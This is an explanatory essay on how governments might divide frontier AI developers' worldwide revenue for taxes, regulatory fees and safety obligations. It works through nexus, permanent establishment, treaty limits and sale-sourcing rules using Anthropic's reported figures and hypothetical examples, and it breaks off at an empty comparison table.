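# Dividing the worldwide revenue of AI developers among countries for levies and safety obligations

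## What is being divided, and who claims a share

Frontier developers are the companies that train and sell the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are only a few of them, most are American, and they sell to customers almost everywhere. A government whose citizens use one of these models may need staff to test the model, investigators to follow up accidents, money for people the model harms, and perhaps ordinary tax revenue as well. But the company that sells the model is abroad, pays most of its taxes abroad, and may have no office in the country. If the government wants the company to help pay, it has to decide how much of the company's income it may claim, and on what grounds.

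A developer's home country is where it is resident and does most of its research. A market country is any country where it has customers or users, with or without an office there. The home country of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the United States. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public, lists Delaware as the place of incorporation and San Francisco as the head office. Its market countries are harder to list. According to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026), the company has subsidiaries and operations in the UK, the EU, Canada and the Asia-Pacific region, but it also has customers in places where it has neither.

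A hypothetical developer has worldwide revenue of €60bn a year, meaning all sales by its corporate group in every country. Its local revenue in Country X, meaning sales to customers there, is €3bn, or 5 per cent of the total. The developer makes a profit of €12bn in a good year and a loss in a bad year, though its revenue is the same in both.

### Revenue, profit and four kinds of payment

Revenue is the money a company takes from its customers before subtracting any costs. Profit is what remains after it has paid for staff, computers, electricity and everything else. The company has €3bn of sales in Country X in both years but makes a profit only in the good year. Even then, no particular part of that profit obviously belongs to Country X, because the same research and the same trained model serve every customer. A charge on local sales needs rules for deciding which country a given sale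 belongs to (revenue sourcing). A charge on a share of worldwide profit also needs apportionment, a formula that splits one worldwide total among countries.

Governments want the money for different purposes. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Juliette Faivre and Sarah Cen of Carnegie Mellon University give three reasons for taxing AI: to discourage harmful activity by putting a price on it, to redistribute costs and gains that fall unevenly, and to fund oversight. The paper focuses mainly on American policy, where one government can pursue all three aims at once. Internationally, one country may supervise a model, another may suffer the harm, and a third may collect the developer's tax.

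They also call for different kinds of payment. A tax is a compulsory payment to a government for which the payer gets nothing specific in return, and the money normally goes into the general budget. A regulatory fee pays for the supervision of the companies that pay it, so the regulator's costs limit the total. If Country X spends €30m a year on supervising frontier models, it can collect at most €30m a year in fees from all developers together, however much they sell. A fee that brings in several times the regulator's costs is in effect a tax, and courts and trading partners may well treat it as one. A fine punishes a breach. Developers that keep the rules pay none, so fines are a poor way to fund a regulator whose job is to prevent breaches. A fund contribution goes into a pool with a set purpose, such as compensating people injured by a model, and can be voluntary or compulsory.

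### Trigger, base and ceiling

A law can use a company's revenue to decide whether the company is covered, to calculate a charge, or to cap fines. Confusing these uses makes some laws appear to claim far more revenue than they do. For example, a hypothetical law on frontier models in Country X might cover any developer with worldwide revenue above €500m, charge it 2 per cent of its local revenue, and allow fines of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

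The €500m threshold is a trigger, which determines who has to comply. The invented developer, with worldwide revenue of €60bn, is far above it and would be even if it sold almost nothing in Country X. Worldwide thresholds are usually meant to work this way, because a model's danger depends more on what it can do than on how many subscriptions the company has sold locally. The trigger alone does not require any payment, so two hundred countries could each apply it to the same €60bn without leaving less for the others.

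The 2 per cent charge needs a base, the amount to which the rate applies. Countries have to divide revenue among themselves only when they use it as a base. Here the base is the €3bn of local revenue, so the charge is €60m. If Country X and nineteen other countries each charged 2 per cent of worldwide revenue instead, each would collect €1.2bn and the developer would pay €24bn, twice its profit in the good year, even though no single country's rate looks extreme. If all twenty keep to local revenue, and their sourcing rules place each sale in only one country, the total cannot exceed €1.2bn.

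The maximum fine, set at 3 per cent of revenue, is €1.8bn if measured on worldwide revenue and €90m if measured on local revenue. The smaller sum is less than 1 per cent of the developer's profit in the good year, and a company might reasonably prefer risking it to delaying a product. So there is a sound case for measuring the ceiling on worldwide revenue even where the country has a claim to only 5 per cent of sales. Twenty countries with the same ceiling could in theory fine the developer €36bn for one mistake, which is a serious worry. Dividing the revenue would not solve this, because a ceiling measured on local sales gives a small country almost no power to deter. The remedy is for regulators to take account of each other's fines for the same conduct.

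### What a frontier developer earns, and where

Until 2026, outsiders had little more than leaks and estimates of AI developers' revenue. Anthropic's filing of 26 October provided reported figures for one company. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, gives its revenue as $41m in 2023, $386m in 2024, $4.585bn in 2025 and $16.286bn in the first six months of 2026. A week later the company added its third-quarter results, which Rijo (2026) reports alongside the earlier ones in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

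| Anthropic | Revenue | Operating result | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.585bn | loss of just over $8bn | loss of $41.965bn |
| January to June 2026 | $16.286bn | loss of $693m | loss of $80.748bn |
| July to September 2026 | $16.956bn | loss of $567m | loss of $23.291bn |

The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business. The net result also includes financing, and the net losses are mostly an accounting effect. Changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments accounted for $72.388bn of the half-year net loss, and the company paid no cash for them.

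The change between the second and third quarters matters most to a country that hopes to tax profit. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue grew by about 47 per cent while an operating profit of $974m turned into a loss of $567m. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5bn of computing power rented at short notice and $2bn of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Neither is related to how many people in Country X use the model or to the cost of supervising it.

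Profit also depends on how it is defined. Anthropic's adjusted figures, which leave out pay in shares and the charitable charges, show a third-quarter profit margin of 15 per cent, or roughly $2.5bn. By other measures, the same quarter produced a loss of $567m or $23.3bn. A tax authority would reach a different figure again, since each country calculates taxable profit under its own law. Revenue also varies with the definition used, but much less.

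Much less is public about where the customers are. A short item on a Chinese financial portal, 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), reported that about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, and that about 47 per cent of sales went through distributors such as Amazon and Google. It appeared on 30 September, when the prospectus was still a confidential draft, so both figures are somewhat uncertain. If the one-third share is right, all market countries outside the United States together accounted for about $1.5bn in 2025. The same share of the $33.2bn that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026 would be about $11bn, but the share may well have changed because the business grew so fast.

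A third is also too coarse a figure for any single government to use. In India's case, IANS found no specific disclosure in the prospectus about Indian customers or operations. An Indian official could not use the prospectus to work out how much a 2 per cent charge would raise, and would have to require the company to report its local sales.

Sales through distributors make it harder to tell which country revenue comes from. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude through their cloud services, and Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, noted that each is also an investor in Anthropic, a customer, a supplier and a competitor. When a firm in Country X uses Claude through its Amazon account, Amazon, rather than Anthropic, has the firm's details and sends the bill. Large buyers cause a similar difficulty. Two customers generated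 nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so the addresses the company records for them could noticeably shift the reported split between domestic and foreign revenue, wherever the model's users were.

### Four claims to the money

The home country's claim is the most familiar. Companies ordinarily pay tax on their profit where they are resident and do their work. For a frontier developer, that is where researchers built the model, investors took the risk and public universities trained many of the staff. The home country also shares in the developer's losses, because tax systems generally let a company set past losses against later profits. American politicians and executives already discuss the gains as a national matter. Faivre and Cen list a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would take a one-time tax in stock from large AI companies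 to start a public fund, and a proposal by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, for an American Equity Fund. But the value of that stock depends partly on customers abroad. If a third of sales are foreign, a fund that pays out only to Americans draws a good part of its wealth from people who receive nothing from it.

Market countries argue that they deserve a share because the fraud, the faulty advice and the job losses occur where people and firms use the model, as does much of the cost of supervision. A regulator in the home country answers to voters there and has limited reason to spend money on testing how a model behaves in Country X's language, for example. The home country can reply that buying an import does not normally entitle a country to a share of the seller's profit. A country that imports cars charges value added tax on them, and perhaps a customs duty, but leaves the country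 where the carmaker operates to tax its profit. This is a good argument against a claim to profit in general, but a much weaker one against a fee for supervision, because foreign carmakers also have to meet local safety rules and pay for the tests.

A harder problem for market countries is that sales are a poor measure of exposure to harm. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, reports that over the year to September 2026 about 11,900 large customers provided 74 per cent of revenue and some 40 million smaller ones provided the remaining 26 per cent. Local revenue therefore reflects where companies with big software budgets are more than where most users live. A poor country with millions of users on free or cheap plans would have a lot to supervise but very little revenue to charge. Faivre and Cen also count catastrophic risk among the social harms of AI, and a catastrophe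 could reach a country where the developer has no customers at all. The developer could also pass the charge on to its customers. If it responds to a 2 per cent charge by raising its prices in Country X by 2 per cent, Country X's own firms pay the charge. That may be acceptable if the aim is to fund a regulator, but not if the aim is to make the developer give up some of its gains.

Countries that host data centres can point to measurable burdens on their residents. Faivre and Cen report that the electricity company AEP Ohio told households to expect a bill increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres, and communities elsewhere have described drops in water pressure. This gives the host a claim to something, but it is less clear why that should be a share of the developer's worldwide revenue, when the host controls the land, the grid connection and the water supply.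 Ohio's utilities commission already requires large data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they contract for, for up to twelve years, even if they use less. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax tied directly to data centres' use of electricity. Neither measure requires anyone to know how much an AI company earns, or where. Hosts also have plenty of spending they could tax or charge. Anthropic spent $9.863bn on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58 per cent of its revenue, much of it with suppliers that own buildings and equipment. Competition from other hosts limits what each can charge, and Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move their computing to wherever the tax is lowest.

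The last claimants are the countries whose people wrote, drew or recorded the material on which the models trained. Faivre and Cen put the amount at about 240 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 15 trillion for Meta's more recent Llama 3. In many cases these people neither consented nor were paid, and some now fear that the model will replace them. This is perhaps the strongest of the four claims morally, because without the material there would be no product to sell, but it is the weakest basis for dividing money among countries. There is no accepted method for tracing revenue to a particular body of text, let alone to a country. Counting tokens by language would probably send most of the money to English-speaking countries, above all the United States. The legal position is also uncertain. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors over copyrighted books, an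 American court held that training on the books was fair use. Where a developer does owe something by law, it owes it to the authors, so a government that collected the money would still have to find and pay them.

Of these claims, only those of the home country and the market countries compete for the same money. Both want part of what customers pay, and what one takes either leaves less for the other or makes the developer pay twice. A host can charge for electricity and water, and authors can seek licences or damages, however the developer's worldwide revenue is divided. The amount Country X can collect depends heavily on whether it taxes profit or revenue. If it could tax a share of the invented developer's profit in line with its 5 per cent of sales, it would have €600m to tax in the good year, and a 20 per cent rate would bring in €120m. In the bad year it would collect nothing. The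 2 per cent charge on local revenue brings in €60m in both years, but in the bad year the developer has to pay it out of its reserves or pass it on to its customers.

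## When a foreign AI developer comes under a country's rules

Country X can collect money from the invented developer only if there is a nexus, a link between a company and a country that lets the country tax or regulate it. Country X can define that link however it likes in its own law. But if it has an income tax treaty with the developer's home country, it can tax the profits of that country's companies only where a particular kind of link exists, and sales alone do not create one. Safety laws use other links, most of them much easier to establish, and no comparable network of treaties restricts them.

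### Offices, servers and agents

Most income tax treaties follow a model published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, or a United Nations variant that lets the country where the customers are collect more tax. Under both, only a company's home country may tax its business profit unless the company has a permanent establishment in the other country, meaning a fixed place of business or a dependent agent there. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026) trace the principle to 1928, when a company could hardly make large sales in a country without premises or people there. Even where a company has a permanent establishment, the host country may tax only the profit attributable to that establishment.

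An office that the developer rents and staffs in Country X is the clearest case of a permanent establishment. An employee's home is less clear, and EY's *OECD 2025 Update to the OECD Model Tax Convention* (2025) reports that the OECD revised its commentary in November 2025 to clarify when a home can count. Computers are even harder to classify. Under the OECD commentary, a website has no location because it consists of software and data, but a server does. A server can be a permanent establishment if the company has it at its own disposal, which normally means that the company owns or leases the server and operates it.

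*No Need to Reboot* (Plowgian, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) applies these rules to generative AI. They argue that a developer that buys computing from somebody else's data centre in Country X has bought a service and has no place of business there, even if it chose the building. If it leased the servers and ran them itself, it might have one. Long contracts that reserve a whole hall of chips for one developer fall between the two, because they look more like a lease than ordinary web hosting does. HMRC, the British tax authority, takes the view in its internal manual (*INTM264700*) that a server cannot by itself be a permanent establishment of a business trading through a website on it, whoever owns the machine.

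India is offering to give up some of its claim to tax foreign companies to attract data centres. In February 2026 its government proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that provide cloud services using Indian data centres. PIB, the government's press office, described the aim as long-term certainty for investors. Digital Policy Alert's *Minister of Finance proposed tax holiday till 2047 for foreign cloud services* records that the foreign company would have to serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller. India could still tax the reseller on local sales, but would not tax the foreign company's income from the rest of the world.

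A dependent agent is a person who regularly concludes contracts for the foreign company. In 2015 the OECD proposed a wider test that also covers someone who plays the principal role in winning contracts that the company then signs without material changes. Countries were free to leave the wider test out of their treaties, and the American model treaty does not contain it. A salesperson in Country X who negotiates everything and sends the contract to San Francisco for signature may therefore create a permanent establishment under one treaty but not under another. Software that concludes contracts does not create a permanent establishment under either test because, as Plowgian and colleagues point out, the model defines a person as an individual, a company or another body of persons, and an AI agent is none of these.

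### What a local sales subsidiary is worth

Large companies usually open a subsidiary instead of a branch. The subsidiary is a separate company and pays tax in Country X on its own profit, but owning it does not in itself give the parent a permanent establishment there. Suppose the invented developer's subsidiary employs salespeople and support engineers at a cost of €80m a year, and the parent pays it that cost plus 8 per cent. The subsidiary's taxable profit is €6.4m. The group has €3bn of sales in Country X, but at a tax rate of 20 per cent the country collects €1.28m a year, regardless of how much profit the group makes.

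Tax authorities sometimes argue that such a subsidiary is really the parent's sales operation. NITI Aayog's *Enhancing Certainty, Transparency, and Uniformity in Permanent Establishment and Profit Attribution* (2025), a working paper from the Indian government's policy think tank, traces how far Indian courts and tribunals have accepted this argument. In 2005 a tribunal found that Motorola, the American telecoms manufacturer, had a permanent establishment in India, largely because its employees worked there through a subsidiary and helped to make sales. The Indian operation's accounts showed losses, but the tribunal let the authorities apply Motorola's worldwide profit margin to its Indian sales. Two years later another ruling went against Rolls-Royce and described its subsidiary as almost a sales office.

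India's Supreme Court took a narrower view in a 2007 case about the bank Morgan Stanley. The court held that a subsidiary carrying on its own business was not a permanent establishment of its parent. It added that even where there is a permanent establishment, there is no further profit to tax if the parent already pays the subsidiary what an independent company would have charged (the "arm's length" price). But Morgan Stanley's subsidiary did back-office work, and lower courts have not always extended the ruling to marketing and sales.

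If a tribunal in Country X followed the Motorola approach and applied the developer's worldwide margin to local sales, it could tax the full €600m in the good year, nearly a hundred times what the subsidiary reports. NITI Aayog found that major disputes of this kind take between six and more than twelve years, so neither the developer nor the government could rely on a particular outcome when planning. Australia and New Zealand have tried to settle part of the matter with laws that can treat a foreign seller as having a permanent establishment if a large group arranged its local presence mainly to avoid one.

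### Tests that need no physical presence

Some countries' income tax laws link a foreign company to the country through its sales or users alone. Under the Union of India's *Section 9(9)(d) in The Income Tax Act, 2025* (2025), a foreign company has a "significant economic presence" if its payments from transactions with people in India exceed a set amount, or if it systematically solicits business from, or interacts with, a set number of users. The Income Tax Department's *Threshold for purposes of significant economic presence* (2026) sets these thresholds at two crore rupees (20 million, or roughly €200,000) and 300,000 users. If Country X used the same payment threshold, the developer's €3bn of local sales would be about 15,000 times that amount.

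Nigeria's version, a 2020 ministerial order, set a threshold of ₦25m in annual turnover, then about $65,000. A foreign digital company could also come under the order by using a Nigerian web address or tailoring its site to Nigerians, for instance by showing prices in naira. Colombia, Indonesia, Kenya and Slovakia have related rules. Amount A, the share of profit that the stalled Pillar One deal would have moved to market countries, would also have used local sales to link a company to a country.

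Tax treaties can limit these laws. NITI Aayog explains that India's treaties often override its domestic law for foreign companies, and that they still require a permanent establishment before India can tax business profit. The United States has an income tax treaty with India, so an American developer selling from abroad can exceed India's thresholds and still owe no Indian tax on its business profit. The United States has no such treaty with Nigeria, so the same developer has no treaty protection from Nigeria's rule.

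Even if no treaty blocks the tax, the country has to decide how much profit to assign to a presence that has no staff or equipment. Hebous and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of such laws. The usual method assigns profit according to the work done, the assets used and the risks taken in a country. A purely digital presence may have none of these, so its assigned profit may be close to zero. Nigeria avoids this problem with a final withholding tax, which the payer deducts before sending the payment abroad. Kenya's tax is formally based on presence but in practice works much like a tax on turnover.

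The American states had fewer of these difficulties because they wanted to collect a sales tax, not an income tax. South Dakota required out-of-state sellers to collect its sales tax once, in a year, they delivered more than $100,000 of goods or services into the state or made 200 separate sales there. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the US Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four and overruled its earlier decisions that sellers had no duty to collect a state's sales tax unless they were physically present there. The majority considered physical presence a poor measure of a company's connection to a state. It also noted that South Dakota exempted small sellers, did not apply the law to past sales and had joined an agreement to standardise sales tax rules.

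*Wayfair* interprets the American constitution and gives Country X no rights. It is still useful in argument, since a company in Country X that sold enough AI subscriptions to South Dakotans would have to collect the state's tax even with no physical presence there. But it is a limited precedent, because a sales tax falls on the customer, the seller only collects it, and nobody has to work out where the seller's profit arose.

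### Which charges a treaty blocks

An income tax treaty restricts taxes on income, including later taxes substantially similar to those it lists. It does not cover value added tax (VAT), which is a tax on consumption, so Country X can require a foreign developer to register and charge VAT on subscriptions even though it cannot tax the developer's profit. Governments have also designed digital services taxes, which apply to the local revenue of large digital businesses, to fall outside these treaties. The same reasoning would apply to a levy on local AI revenue or a fee for supervising models. How a charge works matters more than its name, so a "safety contribution" set at 5 per cent of profit would be much easier to challenge under a treaty than one that divides a regulator's costs among developers.

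A levy outside a tax treaty can leave the developer taxed twice. Treaties oblige the home country to give relief for tax that the other country properly charged, but a levy outside the treaty normally brings no such relief. If the developer pays Country X €60m on its local revenue, its home country may let it deduct the payment as a cost, but need not reduce its tax bill by €60m. Hebous and colleagues count double taxation among the main risks of digital services taxes for this reason.

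A withholding tax on payments to a foreign developer is usually still an income tax, and treaties often bar it when the payment is business profit. Many treaties allow it for royalties, which are payments for the use of intellectual property such as copyrights, patents and secret formulas. Governments therefore have a reason to argue that customers of an AI model pay a royalty. Plowgian and colleagues know of governments that already argue this, and think the argument is wrong. The customer receives text that the model generated, but never obtains the model, a right to copy the model or any knowledge of how it works.

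The United Nations has drafted treaty articles that would give market countries the right to tax foreign developers. Article 12B, from 2021, would let the payer's country tax automated digital services even if the provider has no permanent establishment there. Its commentary suggests a rate of 3 or 4 per cent of the gross payment. At 3 per cent, Country X would collect €90m from the invented developer, although the developer could choose to be taxed on its net profit instead. Article 12AA, a broader provision for cross-border services, followed in 2025. Neither article appears in any treaty in force, and each pair of countries would have to negotiate its inclusion.

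### What brings a developer under a safety law

Regulators use a wider range of links to a country. The EU's AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether or not the provider is based in the Union. This includes models supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity, and the Act's preamble lists online interfaces and downloads among the ways a model can reach the market. For AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications, the Act also applies to a provider or user outside the Union if the output is used inside it. A recruiter outside the Union who runs applications through such a tool for a French employer could therefore come under the Act without selling any software in France.

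The UK's Online Safety Act applies to online services with "links with the United Kingdom". A service has such links if it has a significant number of British users or treats Britain as a target market. It also qualifies if people in Britain can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them. This last test requires no customers or revenue, so it is far broader than a permanent establishment test. However, the Act as passed in 2023 dealt mainly with search engines and services where users share content with each other, so a chatbot that offered neither search nor sharing between users could fall outside it however many British users it had.

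California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer by the computing power used to train its model. No clause limits it to companies based in California or selling there, so how far it reaches depends on the courts and the US Constitution. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The text the legislature passed in 2025 covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. On a plain reading, a model running on rented servers in a New York data centre would qualify, although those servers would probably not be a permanent establishment under a tax treaty.

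Governments have a sound reason for defining a foreign developer's link to a country so differently for taxes and for safety rules. A company pays twice when two countries tax the same profit, but it only repeats some work when both require safety tests of the same model.

Suppose Country X has a treaty with the developer's home country, a VAT, and a safety law modelled on the EU's. The developer might sell in Country X through the subsidiary described above, or it might have no office there and sell only through an online interface run from abroad.

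| In Country X | With a sales subsidiary | No office, interface abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | €1.28m, on the subsidiary's profit | None |
| VAT on consumer subscriptions | Due | Due |
| Duties under the safety law | Apply | Apply |
| Share of the regulator's costs, if the law provides for a fee | Payable | Payable |

Closing the office saves the developer €1.28m in tax but leaves all its safety duties in place. Country X can therefore order tests of a model and charge the developer for the tests, even if the developer owes no income tax there. Collecting the money from a company with no office in the country is a separate problem.

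### Downloads, resellers and free users

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. If the invented developer did this with an older model, a company in Country X could run it on its own servers and sell access without paying the developer. Country X could tax the local company's profit, but the developer would have no income from the service to tax. India's definition of significant economic presence mentions software downloads, but its threshold is based on payments, and the developer would receive none. The people using the service would be the local company's users and probably not the developer's.

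Safety law can still apply to the developer, since a free download may count as placing a model on the market. The AI Act exempts open-source providers from some paperwork, except for models it classifies as posing systemic risk. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company counts as the model's provider. The legal duties for an open model may therefore fall on a local firm that had no part in the training and cannot answer many questions about it.

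When customers reach a model only through a cloud company, the tax result depends on the contract. In one arrangement that Plowgian and colleagues describe, the cloud company collects the customer's money, passes it on to the developer and charges for hosting. The developer is the seller and its income is business profit, which Country X cannot tax unless the developer has a permanent establishment there. A host that serves many developers in the ordinary course of its business will generally not be a dependent agent that gives the developer such an establishment.

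In the other arrangement, the cloud company pays the developer for the use of the model and sells the service itself. Plowgian and colleagues accept that a tax authority might then treat the weights as a secret formula and at least part of the payment as a royalty. They counter that the cloud company runs the weights without learning anything from them, much as it would run any other program. They think royalty treatment is more likely if the cloud company may adapt the model for its customers. Suppose a reseller in Country X pays the developer €700m a year and the treaty allows a 10 per cent tax on royalties. Country X collects €70m if the whole payment is a royalty and nothing if it is business profit. If the cloud company's American parent makes the payment instead, Country X may have nothing to withhold, because no money passes from there to the developer. The developer's duties under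 a law like the AI Act would be much the same in each case, because it has supplied the model for distribution.

Free users matter to regulators but bring in little tax. Most people would consider two million non-paying users in Country X a significant number, and it would exceed India's threshold of 300,000. India has also tried to specify what income such users generate. The Union of India's *Section 9(9)(g) in The Income Tax Act, 2025* (2025) includes income from advertising aimed at people in India, from selling data collected from them, and from selling goods or services using that data. A developer that trains on its free users' conversations and sells the improved model elsewhere might have income of the last kind, but it is hard to see how anyone would calculate the amount. An American developer could in any case rely on the treaty.

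### Do the existing tax rules already work?

Plowgian and colleagues think the existing tax rules work for AI developers. They argue that selling access to a model is much like selling other cloud services, and that the rules already tax the income mainly where people did the work and made the investment that produced it. They are tax advisers at KPMG, whose clients include multinational companies, though they write that the views are their own. They especially object to treating an AI agent as a permanent establishment, which is a taxable presence in a country. Someone would have to decide whether software that recommends a holiday counts or only software that books one, and whether the presence belongs to the developer, the company that built the travel app or the cloud host. If the app company pays the developer a flat fee, no part of the developer's income comes from any particular booking.

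Others want to change the rules. Nyamongo, in *Rethinking the nexus rules in the age of artificial intelligence*, argues that permanent establishment is based on human activity in a fixed place, a connection that autonomous AI breaks. Latif (2024), in *Why the U.N. Must Put AI and Data on the Tax Agenda*, proposes "AI-enabled permanent establishments" based on digital presence and user engagement, so that countries in the Global South can tax profits made from their users and data. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government for *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) that the corporate income tax already fails with large multinationals, so governments need something new even if AI changes nothing.

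The KPMG article makes a persuasive case that the rules give an answer in most cases. If a developer has no office in Country X, the rules give Country X no profit to tax. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether having customers in a country should count for anything when countries divide profit. The article assumes it should count for little, and Latif assumes the opposite. But an AI-enabled permanent establishment would run into the same trouble as India's significant economic presence rule unless countries also changed how they assign profit. Country X would gain the right to tax the developer's local profit, but under the usual method that profit could still be close to zero.

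## Deciding which country an AI sale belongs to

The hypothetical developer cannot look up its €3bn of revenue in Country X, because its records list payments from customers, and a customer may have its billing address in one country, its parent company in another and its staff in several more. If Country X and its neighbours assign these payments by different rules, two countries may claim the same payment, or no country may claim it.

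Four existing systems assign digital sales to countries: the draft Pillar One treaty, the UK's digital services tax, the EU's value added tax, and the geographic split of revenue in company accounts. Together they cover most of the choices open to Country X, although none was designed for AI models.

### Four ways to locate a sale

The most detailed rules are in the OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One*, a 2023 text that has never taken effect. Under these rules, a company first sorts its revenue by what customers are mainly paying for, regardless of the label in the contract. Each type of revenue then has its own principle for assigning it to a country. Revenue from online advertising, for example, belongs to the country where the viewer is, while revenue from a service with no special rule belongs to the country where the customer uses the service. This general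 rule would normally cover access to an AI model.

The company then looks for a reliable indicator of where the customer uses the service. For most customers the treaty lists the billing address, the user's profile and the dialling code of the customer's phone number, in no order of priority. An indicator is reliable if the company already depends on it for business or legal purposes, if a third party's records confirm it, or if two listed indicators point to the same country. A multinational's billing address is a poor guide to where its staff work, so for large customers the company must instead use the location reported by the customer or named in the contract. A customer is large if it pays more than €20m a year and is among the company's 200 biggest, or if it pays more than €100m.

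If a company has taken reasonable steps to find an indicator and none is available, the treaty sometimes allows it to use an allocation key, a formula that splits the revenue using published statistics such as each country's share of world GDP. The company must leave out countries where it could not have made sales, for instance because such sales are illegal there.

During the treaty's first three years, companies could use the GDP key for general services without looking for indicators. This would change the result a great deal for AI. The United States produces about a quarter of world GDP but provided roughly two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. A GDP split would have assigned about three-quarters of that revenue to other countries, instead of a third. Some of it would have gone to countries where Anthropic sells nothing, because the transitional rule does not repeat the requirement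 to leave them out.

The UK's digital services tax, which covers search engines, social media and online marketplaces, has a much shorter test. *Part 2 Digital services tax* (2021), part of the Finance Act 2020, defines a UK user as one it is reasonable to assume is an individual normally in the UK or a business established there. According to HMRC's *DST32000*, a page of the tax authority's manual, "established" is a looser idea than tax residence or a permanent establishment. The seller judges where the customer carries on its business from the information it already has, which could include delivery addresses, payment details and IP addresses. HMRC's *DST33000* confirms that the law does not rank these types of information.

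The British test establishes only whether a user is British and does not assign other users to a country. The Pillar One treaty instead divides the company's whole revenue, so each euro can go to only one country. If twenty countries each copied the British test, their combined claims could exceed 100 per cent of a developer's sales.

Under EU VAT rules, a digital sale to a consumer belongs to the country where the consumer lives, and the seller must prove where that is. This normally takes two pieces of evidence that do not contradict each other, such as a billing address and an IP address, according to the trade magazine Taxation (2016). HMRC relaxed this to one piece for British businesses with turnover below about £82,000, because some had found the two-piece requirement difficult. A sale to a business generally belongs to the country where the business is established or, if it buys for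 a fixed office elsewhere, to the country of that office. When the seller is abroad, the business customer usually calculates the VAT and reports it to its own tax authority.

Company accounts are the loosest of the four. American and international accounting standards require a listed company to report revenue from its home country and total revenue from all other countries, and to list separately any foreign country where its revenue is material. The company chooses how to assign revenue to countries but must disclose its method. One company may use the billing address, while another uses the location of the subsidiary that made the sale.

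### Subscriptions, seats and metered access

For a consumer who pays €20 a month for a chatbot, the four systems will nearly always give the same country, because the customer lives there, uses the chatbot there and has a bank card issued there. Travel makes little difference because the British and EU rules are based on where a person normally lives, as is the UK's VAT guidance, *VAT rules for supplies of digital services to consumers*. Errors come from people who hide their location or claim to live elsewhere to get a cheaper subscription. Payment through a phone's app store causes a different problem, because the store may have billing details that the developer lacks.

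This easy case accounts for little of the revenue. 东方财富网 reported that subscriptions brought in less than 20 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Most of the rest presumably came from metered access, where a customer's software sends requests to the model and the customer pays for the amount of text processed.

A company that buys 5,000 business seats pays one bill, but each employee has an account, so the developer can count how many people log in from each country. VAT and the British test would not normally require this count, because the buyer is the company. The treaty would require only large customers to report where they use the service. An engineering firm that pays €3m for seats across six countries could therefore have all €3m assigned to the country on its invoice.

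Metered access leaves much weaker evidence. The IP address shows the location of the server that sends the requests, which may be in a data centre the customer chose for its price. The people who read the answers may be on another continent, and some requests come from automatic processes that nobody watches. The treaty lists IP addresses as an indicator for advertising but not for general services. A developer could still use them if it already relied on them for another purpose, such as blocking access from sanctioned countries. For most metered customers the billing address will be the best evidence available, so Country X should expect the resulting figures to reflect where customers have their head offices and purchasing departments.

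### One sale under four systems

Suppose a French bank's Irish subsidiary pays an American cloud company €10m a year to give 2,000 analysts in India access to the invented developer's model. The cloud company resells the model in its own name, keeping €2m and passing €8m to the developer. The €10m and the €8m are payments for two separate sales, and a levy on the developer concerns only the €8m.

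Under the treaty's principle, the €8m belongs to India, where the analysts use the model. The cloud company bought access only to resell it, so the developer has to find out where the bank uses the model. Either the bank or the cloud company can report this. But for a customer of this size, the cloud company's report could draw on the ordinary list of indicators, which includes the billing address, in this case Dublin. India could object that the address is not a reliable indicator of use when the cloud company knows that the analysts are in India. The treaty supports this objection because it requires every indicator to be consistent with the principle, but Ireland would have an argument too. If neither the bank nor the cloud company reported anything, the €8m could be divided among the world's countries by GDP.

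France would receive a share under another rule. If the bank bought directly from the developer, paid €150m and gave no location of use, the developer could divide the payment among countries by headcount. The treaty takes this headcount from official statistics on where all multinationals from the parent company's country employ people, not from the bank's own staff numbers. The payment would therefore be divided according to where French multinationals in general employ people, even if every user of the model was in India.

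Suppose each country had a levy on AI revenue that used the British location test. According to HMRC's *DST31000*, a business user is normally the company that signs the contract, and a business selling to another business need not trace the chain of sales to the final user. The developer's contract is with the cloud company, so its €8m belongs to the United States. The cloud company's contract is with the Irish subsidiary, so its €10m belongs to Ireland, unless the subsidiary actually carries on its business in India.

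VAT leads to a similar result. The developer's sale to the cloud company is between two American businesses and outside EU VAT. The cloud company's sale belongs to Ireland, where the subsidiary would report VAT of €2.3m at the standard rate of 23 per cent. Banks often cannot reclaim all their VAT, so which country the sale belongs to may matter more to the bank than any levy. If the office in India is a branch of the Irish subsidiary and the subsidiary buys the service for that branch, the sale belongs to India and no EU VAT is due. If the office is a separate Indian company, the Irish subsidiary is still the customer.

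| System | Developer's sale to the cloud company | Cloud company's sale to the bank | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
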